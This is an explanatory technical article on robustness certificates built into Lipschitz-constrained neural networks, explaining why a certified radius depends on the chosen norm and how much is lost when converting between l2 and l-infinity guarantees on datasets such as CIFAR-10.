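# Why robustness certificates built into neural networks depend on the norm

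## What does a certificate built into a network promise?

A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that a classifier will keep its prediction for a given input under every change to that input up to a stated size, called the radius. Some neural networks provide a certificate by construction, without a separate program having to prove it afterwards. Their layers limit how far the output can move when the input changes, so anyone can calculate a safe radius from the scores produced by one forward pass (an ordinary run of the network). The radius is meaningful only together with a norm, which is a rule for measuring the size of a change. The designer fixes the norm when choosing the layers. Converting the radius to another norm later can remove nearly all of it, and the loss grows with the number of input dimensions.

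These guarantees exist because of adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input, often too faint to see in a photograph, that make a classifier err. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery to Battista Biggio's and Christian Szegedy's groups, working independently. In one of the paper's examples, an ordinary ResNet-56 network classified an image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. The top class led the runner-up by 10.2 points, but that lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07 from the image.

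Training on adversarial examples makes a network harder to fool, but it doesn't prove that the network will resist untried attacks. Formal verification can prove robustness for ordinary networks, but the complete version of the problem is NP-complete for networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and picks the most common answer. Its guarantee holds only with a stated probability, and Prach, Brau and colleagues report in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* that it can take up to 100,000 runs of the network for a single input. A certificate built into the network needs only one run, and its guarantee is not probabilistic.

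### Measuring a perturbation

Write a perturbation as a list of numbers δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d), one for each colour channel of each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three channels, so d = 3,072. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Three norms matter here:

- the ℓ1 norm, ‖δ‖₁, is the sum of the absolute changes;
- the ℓ2 norm, ‖δ‖₂, is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares;
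- the ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate.

All three belong to one family, ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δᵢ|^p)^(1/p), with ℓ∞ as the limit when p grows without bound.

Suppose someone brightens one channel value by 0.03, darkens another by 0.04 and leaves the rest alone. This perturbation has ℓ1 size 0.07, ℓ2 size 0.05 and ℓ∞ size 0.04. Changing ten more values by 0.04 each raises the ℓ1 size to 0.47 and the ℓ2 size to about 0.136, while the ℓ∞ size stays at 0.04.

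A threat model is the set of perturbations that a guarantee is meant to cover, usually every δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε for a chosen p and ε. For example, the ℓ∞ threat model at ε = 8/255 lets every channel value of an ordinary 8-bit image move by up to eight of its 255 steps at once. The certified radius of an input is a size, in a stated norm, below which no perturbation of that input can change the prediction. It is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest input with a different prediction, and that distance may be much larger.

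A certificate shows that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated radius. A constant classifier, which gives every image the same label, has an unlimited certified radius for every image but scores only 10% on a balanced ten-class test set.

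### Lipschitz constants and layers

The Lipschitz constant of a function F is the largest ratio of output change to input change. In the ℓp norm it is the smallest L for which

‖F(x) − F(y)‖_p ≤ L · ‖x − y‖_p for all inputs x and y.

A function with L ≤ 1 is 1-Lipschitz: it never stretches the distance between two points.

A network is a chain of layers, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. Suppose layer g, with constant L_g, feeds into layer f, with constant L_f. If two inputs are a distance r apart, their outputs from g are at most L_g · r apart, and their outputs from f are at most L_f · L_g · r apart. The same reasoning extends to any number of layers, so if every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the network is 1-Lipschitz however deep it is. The argument works in any norm, provided that every layer's constant is measured in that same norm.

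For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the Lipschitz constant depends on the norm. In ℓ2 it is the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value of W. In ℓ∞ it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. Biases only shift the output, so they don't affect the constant. Most common activation functions, including ReLU, are already 1-Lipschitz.

Ordinary networks have Lipschitz constants too, so one could train a network as usual and multiply the layer constants afterwards. The resulting bound is sound but so loose that it is nearly useless. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, estimated where the slack arises in a small network they had trained without any constraint. The product of the layer constants exceeded their estimate of the network's true constant by a factor of about 40. Replacing the global constant with a local one around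 each image would have tightened the bound by a further factor of only 1.13. The product equals the true constant only if each layer most stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched most, which rarely happens in an unconstrained network. Designers of by-construction certificates avoid the problem by fixing each layer's constant before training, so that the network has to learn within the limit.

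### From the scores to a radius

A classifier gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin M is the difference between the highest and second-highest scores. M alone doesn't measure robustness, because multiplying every score by ten also multiplies M by ten without moving any decision boundary. The Lipschitz constant L grows by the same factor, so the ratio M/L doesn't change with scale and is informative about robustness.

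To change the prediction, a perturbation has to close the gap between the top class and some rival, and the runner-up is the closest. The cheapest way to close a gap of M is to push the top score down by M/2 and the runner-up's score up by M/2. (In ℓ1 every split costs the same.) Measured in ℓp, that output change has size

(2 · (M/2)^p)^(1/p) = 2^(1/p) · M/2.

Any output change that overturns the prediction is at least this large. A perturbation δ can move the output by at most L · ‖δ‖_p. So the prediction is safe as long as

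‖δ‖_p < M · 2^(1/p) / (2L).

In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) state that when L = 1, the certified radius is M/2 for ℓ∞, M/√2 for ℓ2 and M for ℓ1.

Suppose a network scores a picture 0.9 for cat, 0.4 for dog and less for everything else, so the margin is 0.5. If the network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, the certified radius is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354 in ℓ2. If the picture does show a cat, it counts towards certified robust accuracy at 72/255 (about 0.282) but not at 108/255 (about 0.424). If the network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ∞, the same scores give a radius of 0.25 in ℓ∞. This is by far the stronger guarantee, despite the smaller number, because it allows all 3,072 values to change by almost 0.25 at once. The constants 1/2 and 1/√2 come from the two competing scores and don't depend on the number of pixels.

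The guarantee is a theorem about real numbers, but a deployed certifier is a program, and the radius it reports can be wrong if it miscalculates L, even though the theorem is correct. Because the radius has L in the denominator, underestimating L makes the radius too large. The power method, often used to compute spectral norms, approaches the true value from below, so a program that stops it early overstates its certificates. Brau and colleagues describe a more drastic failure that Tobler and colleagues demonstrated in the reference code of GloRo, a well-known certified training method. The code certified 98.42% of the test images of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, even though there were many adversarial examples within that radius.

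### The dual norm

For a linear classifier no bound is necessary, because the exact radius has a closed form. Let the score be s(x) = w·x + b, with the sign of s deciding between two classes. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and Hölder's inequality limits that change:

|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖·‖_q is the dual of ‖·‖_p, and ‖w‖_q is the largest change in the score per unit of perturbation. Some perturbation δ always achieves this rate, so the distance from x to the decision boundary is exactly |s(x)| / ‖w‖_q.

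The pairing follows from the attacker's best strategy under each norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, every coordinate may move by up to ε, so the best attack moves each one by ε in the direction that worsens the output. The total effect is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1. Under an ℓ1 budget, the absolute changes may total at most ε, so the best attack changes only the coordinate with the largest absolute weight, and the dual is ℓ∞. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best attack points along w, and the dual is again ℓ2.

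Suppose a linear classifier with weights w = (0.6, 0.8) gives an input a score of 0.7. The weights have ℓ2 norm 1, ℓ1 norm 1.4 and ℓ∞ norm 0.8. For the same classifier and decision boundary, the exact radius is therefore 0.7/1 = 0.7 in ℓ2, 0.7/1.4 = 0.5 in ℓ∞ and 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 in ℓ1.

With several classes, the relevant weight vector is the difference between the weights of the two competing classes. Tsuzuku and colleagues use this to refine the ℓ2 certificate of a deep network. They treat the last layer as a linear classifier, divide each gap between scores by the ℓ2 norm of the corresponding weight difference, and apply a general Lipschitz constant only to the layers underneath. For a nonlinear function, the gradient replaces w, and the Lipschitz constant of a smooth score difference is the largest dual norm its gradient reaches anywhere.

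### Two families of networks

Most by-construction certificates come from ℓ2-Lipschitz networks, which keep the spectral norm of every layer at or below 1. One way to do this is to divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value (spectral normalisation). Another is to force the matrix to be orthogonal, which means that it preserves Euclidean length exactly. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) extended the orthogonal approach to convolutions. It explained that a layer whose norm only has to stay at or below 1 can shrink the gradient a little at every step of training, and over many layers the network ends up much flatter than the constraint requires, which makes its margins small. A residual layer can instead subtract from its input a correction scaled so that the whole layer stays 1-Lipschitz. Prach and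 colleagues trained seven such constructions on the same architecture with the same 24-hour budget. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 on CIFAR-10, the best model of each type reached between 61.1% and 66.3% certified robust accuracy, so the choice of layer matters, but not greatly. The approach also scales to large models, and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trained orthogonal networks with up to two billion parameters.

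ℓ∞-native networks are fewer and less conventional. Their neurons are 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm whatever their parameters, and a network made by stacking them is too. The original design, from *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021), replaces the usual weighted sum with the ℓ∞ distance between the input and a stored vector. In SortNet, a generalisation by Zhang and colleagues, each neuron sorts its inputs by size and then takes a weighted sum, using weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1.

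Each family has its customary test radii, and they differ:

| Dataset | ℓ2-Lipschitz networks (radius in ℓ2) | ℓ∞-native networks (radius in ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| ImageNet | 36/255 and 1 | 1/255, on images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels |

On CIFAR-10, without extra training data, the larger of the two networks that Hu and colleagues report certifies 73.2% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 43.3% at 108/255. SortNet, with a separately trained model for each radius, certifies 56.94% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 and 40.39% at 8/255. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the best figure is 41.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 in Hu and colleagues' paper and 9.54% at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255 in the SortNet paper.

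The two radii in the CIFAR-10 row are measured in different norms, so 36/255 is not necessarily a tougher test than 8/255. An attacker limited to 36/255 in ℓ2 could change one channel value by 36 steps but could not then change any of the other 3,071, whereas an attacker limited to 8/255 in ℓ∞ could change all of them by eight steps each. A percentage in one column also doesn't imply anything definite about the other, because the radius formula takes a Lipschitz constant in one norm and returns a radius in that norm. A network that is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2 also has some Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞, but nothing in its construction keeps that constant near 1.

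## How does a certified radius convert from one norm to another?

An ℓ2 certificate of radius r covers a ball around the input, containing every image at a Euclidean distance less than r. An ℓ∞ certificate covers a cube, and an ℓ1 certificate covers a diamond with its corners on the axes. If we know nothing more about the network, we restate a certificate in another norm by finding the largest set of the new shape that fits inside the old one. In two dimensions the radius shrinks only a little, since the largest square inside a circle of radius 1 extends 0.71 from the centre along each axis. In 3,072 dimensions the largest cube inside a ball of radius 1 extends only 0.018, because each extra axis moves the corners of a cube of a given width further from its centre.

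### The inequality between norms

Let p be smaller than q, and count 1/∞ as 0. For every perturbation δ with d coordinates,

‖δ‖_q ≤ ‖δ‖_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ‖δ‖_q.

To prove the left half, it is enough to check perturbations with ‖δ‖_p = 1, because multiplying δ by a constant multiplies both norms by the same factor. No coordinate of such a perturbation exceeds 1 in absolute value, and a number between 0 and 1 doesn't grow when its exponent rises. So Σ|δᵢ|^q ≤ Σ|δᵢ|^p = 1, and therefore ‖δ‖_q ≤ 1. If q is infinite, ‖δ‖_q is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, which is also at most 1.

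The right half comes from Hölder's inequality, applied to the numbers |δᵢ|^p and a list of d ones:

Σ|δᵢ|^p ≤ (Σ|δᵢ|^q)^(p/q) · d^(1 − p/q).

Taking the p-th root of both sides gives the result. If q is infinite, the sum on the left has d terms, each at most ‖δ‖∞^p, so its p-th root is at most d^(1/p) · ‖δ‖∞.

The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes of a perturbation δ are equal when δ changes a single coordinate, and the ratios between them are largest when δ changes every coordinate by the same absolute amount. Changing one channel value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 gives a perturbation of size 0.1 in all three norms. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.1 leaves the ℓ∞ size at 0.1 but raises the ℓ2 size to 5.54 and the ℓ1 size to 307.2.

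Suppose the certified radius is r in the ℓp norm. In a norm with a larger exponent q, the certificate covers every perturbation smaller than r / d^(1/p − 1/q), where d is the input dimension, because the ℓp size of such a perturbation is below r. The number d^(1/p − 1/q) is the conversion factor. In a norm with a smaller exponent, the radius stays r, because a perturbation's ℓp size is never larger than its size in that norm.

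| Certificate | Read in ℓ1 | Read in ℓ2 | Read in ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| r in ℓ1 | r | r/√d | r/d |
| r in ℓ2 | r | r | r/√d |
| r in ℓ∞ | r | r | r |

None of these entries can be increased without more information about the network, because the perturbations for which the inequality is an equality lie on the boundary of the region certified in the original norm.

Converting an ℓ∞ certificate to an ℓ2 certificate leaves the radius unchanged but weakens the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 covers some perturbations with an ℓ2 length of 1.74. The converted certificate covers only perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 8/255, or about 0.031. This is small for an ℓ2 radius, at less than a quarter of 36/255, the smallest ℓ2 radius at which researchers usually test CIFAR-10 networks.

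An appendix to *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) converts an ℓ1 radius of 4 on CIFAR-10, from earlier work by Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, to ℓ2. Dividing by √d = √3,072 ≈ 55.4 gives an ℓ2 radius of about 0.072, roughly half of 36/255. In ℓ∞ the same certificate would shrink by a factor of 3,072, to a third of one 8-bit step. The appendix also states the bound in the other direction as ‖x‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖x‖₁. This is true but far too weak, since ‖x‖₂ ≤ ‖x‖₁ always holds. Using the weaker bound to convert an ℓ2 radius to ℓ1 would give a radius √d times smaller than necessary.

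### The usual radii, converted

Applied to the customary test radii, the rule gives these figures:

| Certificate | d | Radius in the other norm |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ2 1.58 | 784 | ℓ∞ 0.056 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 36/255 | 3,072 | ℓ∞ 0.65/255 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 72/255 | 3,072 | ℓ∞ 1.30/255 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 | 3,072 | ℓ∞ 1.95/255 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224, ℓ2 1 | 150,528 | ℓ∞ 0.66/255 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 3,072 | ℓ2 0.008 |
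| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 3,072 | ℓ2 0.031 |

Even the largest of the three ℓ2 radii for CIFAR-10, once converted, falls just short of 2/255, the smaller of the two ℓ∞ radii. Two different 8-bit images differ by at least 1/255 in some channel value, so no other 8-bit image lies within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.65/255 from the original. If the attacker has to submit an 8-bit file, a converted certificate with that radius covers only the original image. The converted ImageNet radius is also too small to cover any other 8-bit image.

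An ℓ2 certificate on CIFAR-10 must reach a radius of about 0.435 to imply an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, and about 1.74 to imply 8/255. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) use randomised smoothing and report certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 up to an ℓ2 radius of 2.25. At 1.75, they certify 24% of test images without extra data. That radius converts to 8.05/255 in ℓ∞, so the same 24% hold, with high probability, at 8/255, where SortNet certifies about 40%. On ImageNet, they certify 17% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 3.5, the largest radius they report, which converts to 2.3/255 at 224 × 224 pixels.

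Doubling the width and height of an image multiplies d by four and halves the ℓ∞ radius that a fixed ℓ2 radius implies. But the fixed ℓ2 radius also becomes easier to achieve. Replacing each pixel with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels doubles all ℓ2 distances between images and leaves the ℓ∞ distances unchanged. An ℓ2 radius of 1 is therefore a much weaker requirement on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and part of the apparent loss of ℓ∞ radius at high resolution comes from holding the ℓ2 radius constant.

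### When the choice of norm matters

Two threat models are sometimes nested, in which case a guarantee for the larger one settles both. The ℓ2 ball of radius ε2 lies inside the ℓ∞ cube of radius ε∞ when ε2 ≤ ε∞. The cube lies inside the ball when its corners do, which means √d · ε∞ ≤ ε2. Neither contains the other exactly when

ε∞ < ε2 < √d · ε∞.

For ε∞ = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this window runs from 0.031 to 1.74. For ε∞ = 2/255 it runs from 2/255 to about 110.9/255, so the common ℓ2 radius of 108/255 is just inside. Every combination of the common ℓ2 and ℓ∞ radii for CIFAR-10 falls within the window, as does every combination for MNIST. For these pairs, each threat model contains perturbations that the other leaves out, so the designer has to choose between them or certify both. Other pairs of norms work the same way with their own conversion factors. For example, the window for ℓ1 against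 an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 runs from 0.031 to 96.4.

Restricting pixel values to between 0 and 1 cuts off part of both sets, but it doesn't change the condition at these sizes. Every channel value can move by 8/255 in at least one direction, so for every image, at least one corner of the cube, at an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, is still a valid image.

*Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) tests CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, a pair in the middle of the range where neither guarantee implies the other. A model trained for ℓ∞ had 6.0% certified accuracy in ℓ2, and one trained for ℓ2 had 0% in ℓ∞. Conversion could not have certified either model at the other radius, because an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees only 2.3/255 in ℓ∞, and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 guarantees only 0.031 in ℓ2. The paper used ordinary networks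 and a separate verifier, so its results don't measure certificates built into the network.

### Two points in 3,072 dimensions

The conversion factor allows for the worst-case perturbation, but the classes in a dataset may not differ in that worst-case way. How much robustness a conversion actually loses depends on how the classes differ. The smallest possible dataset, with one image a from one class and one image b from another, is enough to show this. Each image has 3,072 values.

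In any norm, a classifier that correctly labels two images a and b from different classes cannot have a certified radius above half their distance at both, because the midpoint would then need two labels. A classifier can attain half the distance by using −‖x − a‖ and −‖x − b‖ as the class scores. Each score is 1-Lipschitz and the margin at a is ‖a − b‖, so the prediction does not change within half that distance of a. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) proves the same result for any dataset whose classes are separated, using the distance from x to the nearest member of each class.

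Suppose a and b differ by 0.1 in every value. Their ℓ∞ distance is 0.1 and their ℓ2 distance is 5.54, so the best possible radii are 0.05 in ℓ∞ and 2.77 in ℓ2. Dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d ≈ 55.4 gives the best possible ℓ∞ radius, so converting in this direction loses nothing. An ℓ∞ certificate of 0.05, however, converts to an ℓ2 radius of only 0.05, which is smaller than the best possible ℓ2 radius by a factor of √d.

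If a and b differ by 0.1 in a single value and agree everywhere else, they are 0.1 apart in both norms, and the best radius is 0.05 in either. Converting the ℓ∞ certificate to ℓ2 still gives a radius of 0.05, but converting the ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ gives only 0.0009.

Most pairs of images lie between these extremes. Write D₂ and D∞ for the two distances and ρ = D₂/D∞ for their ratio, which the inequality keeps between 1 and √d. The best ℓ2 certificate is D₂/2. Converted to ℓ∞ it becomes D₂/(2√d), whereas a certificate made for ℓ∞ could reach D∞/2, so the loss is a factor of

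(D∞/2) ÷ (D₂/(2√d)) = √d/ρ.

The best ℓ∞ certificate, D∞/2, guarantees the same radius in ℓ2. A radius of D₂/2 was possible there, so the conversion loses a factor of ρ = D₂/D∞. Converting the best ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ loses a factor of √d/ρ. The product of the two losses is √d for any images, so data that reduce one loss increase the other. On CIFAR-10 the losses would be equal at ρ ≈ 7.4, and at least one of them is always about 7.4 or more.

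If k values change, all by the same amount, the ratio ρ is √k. This is always the case when both images contain only black and white pixels. Any two different images of this kind are at an ℓ∞ distance of exactly 1, and Zhang and colleagues show that a 1-Lipschitz nearest-neighbour classifier then certifies an ℓ∞ radius of 1/2, however few pixels distinguish the classes.

This idealised calculation treats a certificate as a single number derived from a global Lipschitz constant, and assumes that the classifier reaches the best possible radius in the norm for which it was designed. A classifier's true radius in the second norm can be much larger than the converted one. One example is the linear classifier whose boundary perpendicularly bisects the line segment from a to b. By the dual-norm formula, its exact radii are 2.77 in ℓ2 and 0.05 in ℓ∞ when the images differ everywhere, and 0.05 in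 both norms when they differ in one value. All of these radii are optimal, so any loss comes from the conversion.

But the radius can also shrink because the classifier itself is less robust in the other norm. For the images a and b that differ everywhere, the classifier that picks whichever is nearer in ℓ∞ distance has the best possible ℓ∞ radius. Yet moving one value of a by 0.11 toward b, and leaving the other 3,071 alone, puts the image 0.11 from a but only 0.1 from b, so the prediction flips. That perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.11, while a different classifier could have had a certified ℓ2 radius of 2.77 on the same images.

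For any linear classifier, the effect of changing norms can be calculated exactly. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, prove that changing the norm only stretches the curve of error against perturbation size, by the ratio of the two dual norms of the weights. Between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ the ratio is ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which lies between 1 and √d. Because this ratio differs between classifiers, their robustness ranking can change with the norm. Risse and colleagues construct two linear classifiers, one of which is always more robust in ℓ∞ but less robust than the other over a range of ℓ2 radii.

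### How far apart are the classes in real datasets?

The same calculation applies to a whole dataset if D₂ and D∞ stand for the smallest distances between images of different classes. In each norm, half the smallest distance is the largest radius that can be certified at every image. The closest pair in ℓ2 need not be the closest pair in ℓ∞.

Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distance from each CIFAR-10 training image to the nearest training image with a different label and found a minimum of 0.212. The minimum from test images to training images was 0.220. The training-set minimum was 0.737 for MNIST, 0.180 for a subset of ImageNet classes, and 0.094 for SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The ImageNet and SVHN figures exclude a handful of duplicates and very noisy images. Siedel, Vock and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption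 Robustness*, combined the CIFAR-10 training and test sets and also found a minimum of 0.212, or 54/255. A classifier could therefore label every CIFAR-10 image correctly and keep each label fixed up to an ℓ∞ radius of half that distance, 27/255, which is more than three times the usual 8/255.

*Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) proves that a two-layer ℓ∞-distance net with one hidden neuron per image can certify every image in a separated dataset at a radius of half the separation. The network acts as a nearest-neighbour classifier, so it needs the labelled images in advance, and the proof doesn't establish its accuracy on new ones. Yang and colleagues similarly caution that they measured separation in samples, and the underlying distributions may be closer together. Separation limits the radius that can be certified for every image, and trained networks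 are still far below that limit.

Calculating ρ also requires ℓ2 distances. Risse and colleagues measured both kinds of distance on the same images, using 10,000 from each dataset except Tiny ImageNet, where they used 98,139. The last three columns below are calculated from their minimum distances.

| Dataset | Smallest ℓ∞ distance | Smallest ℓ2 distance | ρ | Loss from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ (√d/ρ) | Loss from ℓ∞ to ℓ2 (ρ) |
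|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.88 | 3.03 | 3.4 | 8.1 | 3.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.36 | 2.00 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| German traffic signs | 0.07 | 0.90 | 13 | 4.3 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 3.61 | 13 | 4.1 | 13 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.27 | 5.24 | 19 | 5.7 | 19 |

None of these datasets is close to either extreme. On MNIST, where the closest images of different digits still have a pixel that goes nearly from black to white, ρ is small and the ℓ2 certificate loses more when converted. On the colour datasets, the differences spread over many values and the ℓ∞ certificate loses more. The ratio on CIFAR-10 is what we would get if about 180 of the 3,072 values differed by the full amount and the rest didn't differ at all. The ℓ1 distances are consistent with this. The smallest on CIFAR-10 is 130.77, so an ideal ℓ1 certificate would lose only a factor of 1.5 when converted to ℓ2, while an ideal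 ℓ2 certificate would lose a factor of 36 when converted to ℓ1.

These losses are far below the worst-case factor of 55.4, but they are large enough to matter at the usual radii. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the best uniform ℓ2 radius is 1.8, which converts to 8.3/255 in ℓ∞. A perfect ℓ2 certificate would therefore barely exceed the customary ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, while an ℓ∞ certificate could reach 34/255. In the other direction, the best uniform ℓ∞ radius is 0.135, which converts to the same value in ℓ2, slightly below the easiest ℓ2 benchmark of 36/255. On the full dataset it drops to 27/255, so even a perfect ℓ∞ certificate could not meet that benchmark for every CIFAR-10 image by conversion alone.

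The value of 13 for CIFAR-10 is uncertain because a sample of 10,000 images misses some close pairs. In the full dataset, the smallest ℓ∞ distance is 0.212 and the smallest ℓ2 distance is at most 3.61, so the true ρ is at most 17 and the loss in converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ is at least 3.3.

A minimum also depends on a single pair of images, and most images are farther from the other classes. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) describes a measure that uses many pairs. It takes 2,000 training images from each of two classes and links two images of different classes if an attacker with a given budget could move both to the same point. It then matches as many linked pairs as possible, and any classifier must make at least one error on each matched pair. Under ℓ∞ the classes were so well separated that the bounds were of little interest. Under ℓ2 the attacker needed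 a much larger budget to reduce every classifier to guessing on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 classes are therefore far enough apart to allow robust classification in either norm, so overlap between classes cannot explain the low certified accuracies of current networks.

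## Why do ℓ2-Lipschitz networks certify so little under ℓ∞?

Dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d gives a safe ℓ∞ radius for any network, but a particular network may be much more robust than that. How much more depends on its gradient, the list of rates at which a score changes as each input value changes. An ℓ2-Lipschitz network limits the Euclidean length of this list. But an ℓ∞ attacker can change every input value by the full radius at once, so the damage depends on the sum of the absolute rates, which can be up to √d times the length.

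### Sparse and dense gradients

Let g(x) be the score of the predicted class minus the score of a rival. If the network is 1-Lipschitz in ℓ2, the gradient ∇g has an ℓ2 norm of at most √2, because g is a difference of two outputs. Moving in a straight line from x to x + δ changes g by the average of ∇g · δ along the line, so

|g(x + δ) − g(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖∞ · G₁,

where G₁ is the largest ℓ1 norm of ∇g on the line. If G₁ has the same limit on every such line and for every rival, a margin of M is safe against all ℓ∞ perturbations smaller than M/G₁. The ℓ2 constraint implies only that G₁ ≤ √2 · √d. Substituting this limit gives M/(√2 · √d), which is the converted radius.

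The ratio ‖∇g‖₁/‖∇g‖₂ measures how dense the gradient is. Suppose that g is linear, so that the gradient is the same everywhere, and that the exact ℓ2 radius of a CIFAR-10 image is 108/255. The exact ℓ∞ radius is then 108/255 divided by the density:

| Gradient | ‖∇g‖₁/‖∇g‖₂ | Exact ℓ∞ radius |
|---|---|---|
| One non-zero entry | 1 | 108/255 |
| 182 equal entries, the rest zero | 13.5 | 8/255 |
| Gaussian-like entries | 44.2 | 2.44/255 |
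| 3,072 entries of equal size | 55.4 | 1.95/255 |

The third row applies when the entries look like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. The average absolute value of such a draw is s√(2/π), so the ℓ1 norm is about ds√(2/π). The ℓ2 norm is about s√d, so the ratio is about √(2/π) · √d ≈ 0.8√d.

The ℓ2 certificate is the same for all four gradients, so the ℓ∞ radius converted from it, 1.95/255, must be safe for the densest one, the flat gradient. For that gradient the converted radius is exact, and a slightly larger perturbation changes the prediction. For the Gaussian-like gradient, the true radius is only 25% larger. In both cases the classifier really is fragile under ℓ∞. The converted radius seriously understates robustness only if the gradient is sparse. For the true radius to reach 8/255, the gradient would have to be as concentrated as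 one spread evenly over 6% of the input values.

Training under an ℓ2 constraint doesn't encourage such concentration. Let v be the difference between two images that a linear classifier has to separate. Among weight vectors with an ℓ2 norm of 1, v/‖v‖₂ puts the two scores furthest apart, and it is exactly as dense as v. Under an ℓ1 constraint, the best choice would instead put all the weight on the value where the images differ most. In the CIFAR-10 sample that Risse and colleagues measured, the smallest ℓ1 distance between classes is 36 times the smallest ℓ2 distance. If a single pair of images had both distances, the best ℓ2 classifier for that pair would have a gradient density of 36, or 0.65√d, and an ℓ2 radius of 108/255 would mean an ℓ∞ radius of about 3/255.

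### Gradient density in real networks

Ordinary networks start training with dense gradients. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2019) proved that the ℓ1 norm of the gradient grows as √d at initialisation, while the ℓ2 norm doesn't depend on d. A single neuron connected to every pixel shows why. Standard initialisation gives each weight a variance proportional to 1/d, so that the neuron's output has about the same size whatever the number of inputs. Each weight then has a typical size of 1/√d, so the squares of the d weights add up to about 1, while their absolute values add up to about √d.

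For a deep network, the derivative of an output with respect to one pixel is a sum over all paths from the pixel to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if a ReLU on the way is inactive. The theorem assumes that:

- each ReLU is active half the time, independently of the weights;
- weights have mean zero and variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the neuron;
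- weights in different layers are independent, and weights within a neuron are uncorrelated.

A fully connected network with hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ neurons has n₁n₂ paths from each pixel to an output. The expected square of one path's contribution to the derivative is (1/d)(1/n₁)(1/n₂), because the factor 2 in each variance cancels the one-half chance that the ReLU is active. The cross terms between paths average to zero, so the expected squared derivative is 1/d, regardless of the width or number of the hidden layers. Across all d pixels, the gradient has an ℓ2 norm of about 1 and an ℓ1 norm of order √d.

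The same result holds for convolutional networks, apart from small effects at the image border. The theorem does not cover residual connections, whose weights break the variance assumption, although Simon-Gabriel and colleagues expect the same principle to apply. Replacing strided layers with average pooling also breaks the assumption, and it reduces the gradients. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues earlier predicted from a linear model that vulnerability would grow in proportion to d, but they didn't account for the weights shrinking as d increases.

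These assumptions fail once training begins, so the researchers tested the prediction on trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying adjacent pixels, then trained similar convolutional networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. After ordinary training, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient and the vulnerability to attack still grew in proportion to √d, while accuracy on unperturbed images stayed the same. Training on adversarial examples reduced the growth, and strong enough regularisation stopped it, at about the point where accuracy began to fall. A network can therefore learn to ignore the extra dimensions, at least when they contain only copies.

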